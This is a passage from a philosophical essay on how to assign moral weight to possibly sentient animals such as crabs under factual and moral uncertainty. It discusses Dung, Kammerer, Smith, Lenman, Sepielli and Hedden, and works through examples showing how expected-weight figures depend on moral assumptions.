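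The weak point in this defense is the choice between the two forms of materialism. Dung argues that we have strong reasons to keep both the moral importance of sentience and mostly determinate moral status, and that the first form of materialism is contentious enough to give up instead. He makes this choice without relying on evidence about minds. That is reasonable for someone who is surer of the ethics than of the philosophy of mind, but it won't persuade someone who takes the reverse view.

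One such critic, Kammerer, complains in *Ethics without sentience* that philosophers use sentience as a "magic bullet" that gives some creatures a special moral status, while disagreeing about what it is or how it does this. He compares it to the will of God, which people agreed they had to obey while disagreeing about what God wanted. He thinks materialism implies either that consciousness, as philosophers usually describe it, doesn't exist, or that it is quite different from how it seems to us. Yet the main reason to think consciousness matters so much is how it seems. For example, pain appears obviously bad when we attend to it. Kammerer doubts that we can trust this impression if introspection is so misleading.

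Dung replies that introspection may mislead us into thinking that pain is non-physical but is still reliable about whether we are in pain, and that the belief that pain is bad doesn't require pain to be non-physical. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, answers that this defense has several flaws. Dung's distinction is a good one, but to use it he has to show that introspection is also reliable about the badness of pain. The fact that this badness is compatible with materialism doesn't by itself show that.

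If Kammerer is right, the usual expected weight is wrong, and no study of sentience could correct it. We could infer little about how much crabs matter from a credence of 0.3 that they are sentient, and proof that they aren't sentient wouldn't reduce their weight to zero, since their desires, for example, might still count. Kammerer also warns against replacing sentience with another property that divides all creatures into two classes, so he would not simply apply the same formula to a new property.

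### Can 0.3 mean that a concept partly applies?

Suppose instead that sentience matters and that crabs are borderline cases of it. An analyst who knows this can't use 0.3 to express doubt about whether crabs are sentient. Could the number mean that the concept of sentience applies to them to degree 0.3?

One way to give this a meaning is to replace the vague word "sentient" with a list of precise standards. One standard might require a certain amount of information to reach several parts of the brain, and another might require some self-awareness. We then record how much welfare the being has under each standard, with 0 for any it doesn't meet. A being's welfare becomes a row of numbers, and a human can outscore a crab on some standards and equal it on others.

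This describes a borderline case well, but turning the row into a single number takes another step. Suppose there are ten standards, humans meet all of them, crabs meet three, and a crab has as much welfare as a human on each standard it meets.

| How much the standards count | Crab's weight relative to a human's |
|---|---|
| All ten count equally | 0.30 |
| The crab's three count ten times as much as each of the others | 0.81 |
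| The other seven count ten times as much as each of the crab's | 0.04 |

The crab is the same in every row. Even its weight in the first row depends on how we divide the standards. If we split one of the three it meets into two nearly identical standards, the crab meets four out of eleven, and its weight rises to 0.36. We can learn from biology which standards a crab meets, but how much each standard counts is at least partly a moral question. The model also allows for standards that humans don't meet. If some alien could suffer in a way that we can't, a human's weight of 1 would no longer be the highest possible.

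It is also unclear why partial sentience should bring partial importance. If a charity gives hats to bald men, it doesn't follow that it should give a half-bald man half a hat, or a hat of half the value. Birch has looked for rules for choosing when we know that a being's moral status is indeterminate. Dung reports that Birch found each option unsatisfactory because it treated indeterminate status like either definite status or no status. An intermediate weight seems to avoid both problems, but we need a reason to choose 0.3 rather than 0.2 or 0.7.

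If we could find such a reason, the number would be more like a degree of status than a credence. Helping the crabs would then not be a gamble, and testing whether they are sentient would have no value. The 0.3 would describe the crabs once we had decided how much each standard counts, but we could not reach it by adjusting a credence in the usual way.

### If moral judgments express attitudes

If people who ascribe moral status are expressing an attitude, as in Sachs's third reading, there may be no moral fact for the weight to represent. The analyst can still have a credence that crabs feel pain, because that is an ordinary factual belief. But it is unclear how she should treat her moral doubts, such as whether a crab's pain counts as much as an equal human pain.

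In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2004, first published in 2002), Michael Smith calls evaluative judgment "Janus-faced" because we can be more or less confident in it, as with a belief, but it can also move us to act, as a desire does. He distinguishes a judgment's certitude, which is how confident we are in it, from its importance, which is how desirable it represents something as being. A third feature, robustness, is how stable our confidence is as we learn more.

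An expected weight multiplies certitude by importance, which erases the distinction between them. Suppose Maya and Tom are both sure that crabs feel pain. Maya is certain that a crab's pain counts for a tenth as much as an equal human pain. Tom thinks there is a one in ten chance that it counts equally, and that otherwise it doesn't count at all. Both arrive at a weight of 0.1. If moral judgments are just desires, it is unclear what distinguishes Maya's judgment from Tom's. They may want to spare the crab equally strongly, and a desire's strength is a single quantity, so it can't represent certitude and importance separately. The desire's stability can't represent either of them, because it corresponds to robustness.

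One way to add structure is to appeal to desires about desires. Certitude might be how much Tom wants to care about crabs, in the sense of the amount of care he wants to have, and importance might be the strength of that want. Smith finds it arbitrary to assign them this way rather than the reverse. He also thinks the proposal gives the wrong results, because a strong desire about one's desires would always outweigh a weak one. But we sometimes act on a faint suspicion that something very important is at stake, and sometimes on near certainty about something minor.

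Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, offers a better candidate. It appeals to an improved version of yourself, who is fully informed, thinks more clearly, and is better in whatever other ways you admire. Certitude is your confidence about what your improved self would want, and importance is how strongly you think they would want it. Tom thinks there is a one in ten chance that his improved self would care about a crab's pain as much as an equal human pain. Maya is sure that hers would care a tenth as much. The account distinguishes Tom's view from Maya's without any moral facts, although Lenman presents it only as a possible account.

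Lenman's account would change the result of the second test. Different people can admire different improvements, so Maya's improved self and Tom's might disagree about crabs even after learning the same facts. Their weights could then differ because of their values as well as their evidence, and there might be no common figure to discover.

Other answers to Smith are more ambitious. Expressivists have long faced the Frege–Geach problem of explaining how a moral sentence keeps its meaning within a longer sentence that doesn't express the same attitude. For example, someone who says "If harming crabs is wrong, fishing is wrong" need not disapprove of harming crabs. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any theory with a chance of solving that problem can also solve Smith's. But *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* reports that critics have found the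 earlier attempts, including Sepielli's, unsatisfactory. Makins's *Attitudinal Ambivalence* explores the idea that we can love and hate the same thing at once, and that this ambivalence is the emotional counterpart of doubt.

If none of these answers works, an expressivist can still keep the part of the weight that comes from factual doubt. She can multiply her credence that crabs feel pain by how much she cares about their pain if they do feel it, but she can't discount the result again for moral doubt.

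### What a probability of a moral claim could be

People who do believe in moral facts also need to explain what it means to give a moral principle a probability of 0.3. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, finds that most of the usual kinds of probability don't fit. The probability can't be a frequency, like the share of tosses in which a coin lands heads, because a basic moral principle isn't true on some occasions and false on others. And if such principles are necessarily true or necessarily false, the chance that one is true is always 1 or 0.

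The simplest answer is that the 0.3 is someone's own degree of confidence. Sepielli accepts that people have such degrees of confidence but thinks they aren't enough on their own. A Nazi who was very confident in his moral views isn't excused by his confidence. People also don't usually decide what to do by inspecting their own minds. Someone who is certain that a bridge is unsafe stays off it because the bridge is unsafe, not because she has noticed her own certainty.

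Sepielli therefore prefers epistemic probabilities. "I am 70% confident that she will win" reports the speaker's state of mind. "There is a 70% chance that she will win" expresses the same confidence without being about the speaker, just as "She will win" expresses a belief without mentioning it. In the same way, "There is a 30% chance that a crab's pain counts equally" can be a claim about crabs' pain, rather than about the speaker, and others can dispute it.

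It remains hard to say what makes one such probability better than another. For a coin toss, we can set aside facts that nobody could know yet. But moral principles aren't facts about the future, and if we can discover them by reasoning alone, they may all seem equally available. Sepielli suggests that some moral truths are harder to reach than others, and that the easier ones could be evidence for the harder ones, but he doesn't work out how.

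Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, doubts that moral uncertainty affects what we ought to do. In his terms, what we subjectively ought to do depends on our beliefs about the non-moral facts, while a "super-subjective" ought would also depend on our moral doubts. He tentatively suggests that we don't need the super-subjective ought. One reason is that if reasoning alone can reveal the basic moral truths, everybody is in some sense in a position to know them, whereas nobody can find out by reasoning alone whether a crab feels pain.

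Suppose an analyst has a credence of 0.3 that crabs are sentient. She also thinks that, if they are, a crab's pain is equally likely to count the same as an equal human pain or a tenth as much. Averaging over both kinds of doubt gives an expected weight of 0.3 × 0.55, or 0.165. On Hedden's view, her moral doubts don't belong in the calculation, so the right weight is 0.3 if a crab's pain counts the same and 0.03 if it counts a tenth as much. She can't tell which of these weights is correct. This is a serious drawback in a tool for making decisions, and it is why many philosophers think our moral doubts have to count somehow.

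In *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, Sepielli (2017) says that an answer that includes those doubts would specify a person's best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. A best try can fail, as when a goalkeeper dives the wrong way for a good reason, but her aim is still to stop the shot. The analyst's 0.165 could be part of her best try at treating crabs as they deserve, even though she knows that 0.165 isn't exactly what they deserve.

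### A tool that carries moral commitments

Using an expected weight involves several moral assumptions, so it isn't morally neutral even on the tool reading. Suppose a donor can spare either 1,000 crabs or 80 humans a day of pain of the same intensity. Her credence that crabs are sentient is 0.2, and she is evenly divided between a theory on which equal pains count equally and one on which crab pain counts for nothing. Her expected weight for a crab's pain is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so the 1,000 crabs count as much as 100 humans and she should help them. Each later row of the table changes one assumption.

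| Assumption | What the crabs count for, in humans | Whom she helps |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 100 | Crabs |
| She compares the strongest single claims and doesn't add | 0.1, against 1 for a human | Humans |
| She is averse to waste and squares her chance of achieving anything | 10 | Humans |
| Human pain matters ten times as much on the second theory | 18 | Humans |
| A crab's pain certainly counts for a tenth of a human's, if crabs feel pain | 20 | Humans |

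Her credence that crabs are sentient is 0.2 in every row, so no row depends on new evidence about crabs' nerves or behavior. The choice changes because the rows differ in their assumptions about adding across beings, risk, a common unit, and the conditional weight.

These assumptions aren't part of the idea of choosing well under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even someone who judges outcomes entirely by total welfare doesn't have to be neutral about risk. Expected utility theory requires her to assign higher numbers to better outcomes, but not to assign twice the number to an outcome with twice the welfare.

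The choice of unit can also be reasonable without being neutral. Sepielli imagines a student who learns about factory farming and comes to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to humans. She now thinks that factory farming might be terrible, not that cruelty to humans might be less serious than she had assumed. Holding the badness of human suffering fixed therefore fits her doubts, but not those of someone who suspects that human suffering has special importance.

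An analyst who uses a weight of 0.1 to balance crabs against humans needs moral reasons to trust that number, even if she treats it only as a rule of thumb. A critic might reply that a person can use a method without believing in the principles behind it. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of right, which states what a person ought to do, from a decision procedure, which is a method for working it out. A cook, for example, can boil every egg for seven minutes without thinking there is anything special about seven. But she can taste the egg to check whether the method worked. The analyst can't check whether her weight struck the right balance unless she already has a view about what the right balance is.

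A more technical version of this reply relies on a proof that if someone's choices are consistent in certain ways, some set of numbers represents them, whatever her reasons were. This may be true even of someone who strictly opposes killing. We could let the value of saving lives approach but never exceed 100, and score killing an innocent person at −1,000. Maximizing expected value would then never permit an act certain to kill an innocent person in order to save others, though it would permit up to a 10% risk of killing one if enough lives were at stake. The −1,000 summarizes how this person chooses and need not be her view of what a life is worth.

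A crab's weight could be a summary of this kind, which would commit us to less. But it would also be less useful as a guide, because we would need to know what to choose before we could work out the number. People publish weights to help others with choices they haven't made yet. To apply the number to a new choice, a donor has to assume that the same pattern should continue, which brings back the questions about adding and risk.

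The middle view, that the number is a tool whose use involves moral commitments, is therefore more accurate than either simple reading. An analyst who gives a crab a weight of 0.1 can truthfully say that she isn't measuring the crab's importance, but she can't say that her figure rests only on science or that anyone who accepts her evidence must accept it. Her choices about how to add interests, treat risk and set a unit concern how to compare interests in general. The conditional weight, however, is a claim about the crab, and proof that crabs are sentient would not show whether that claim is true.
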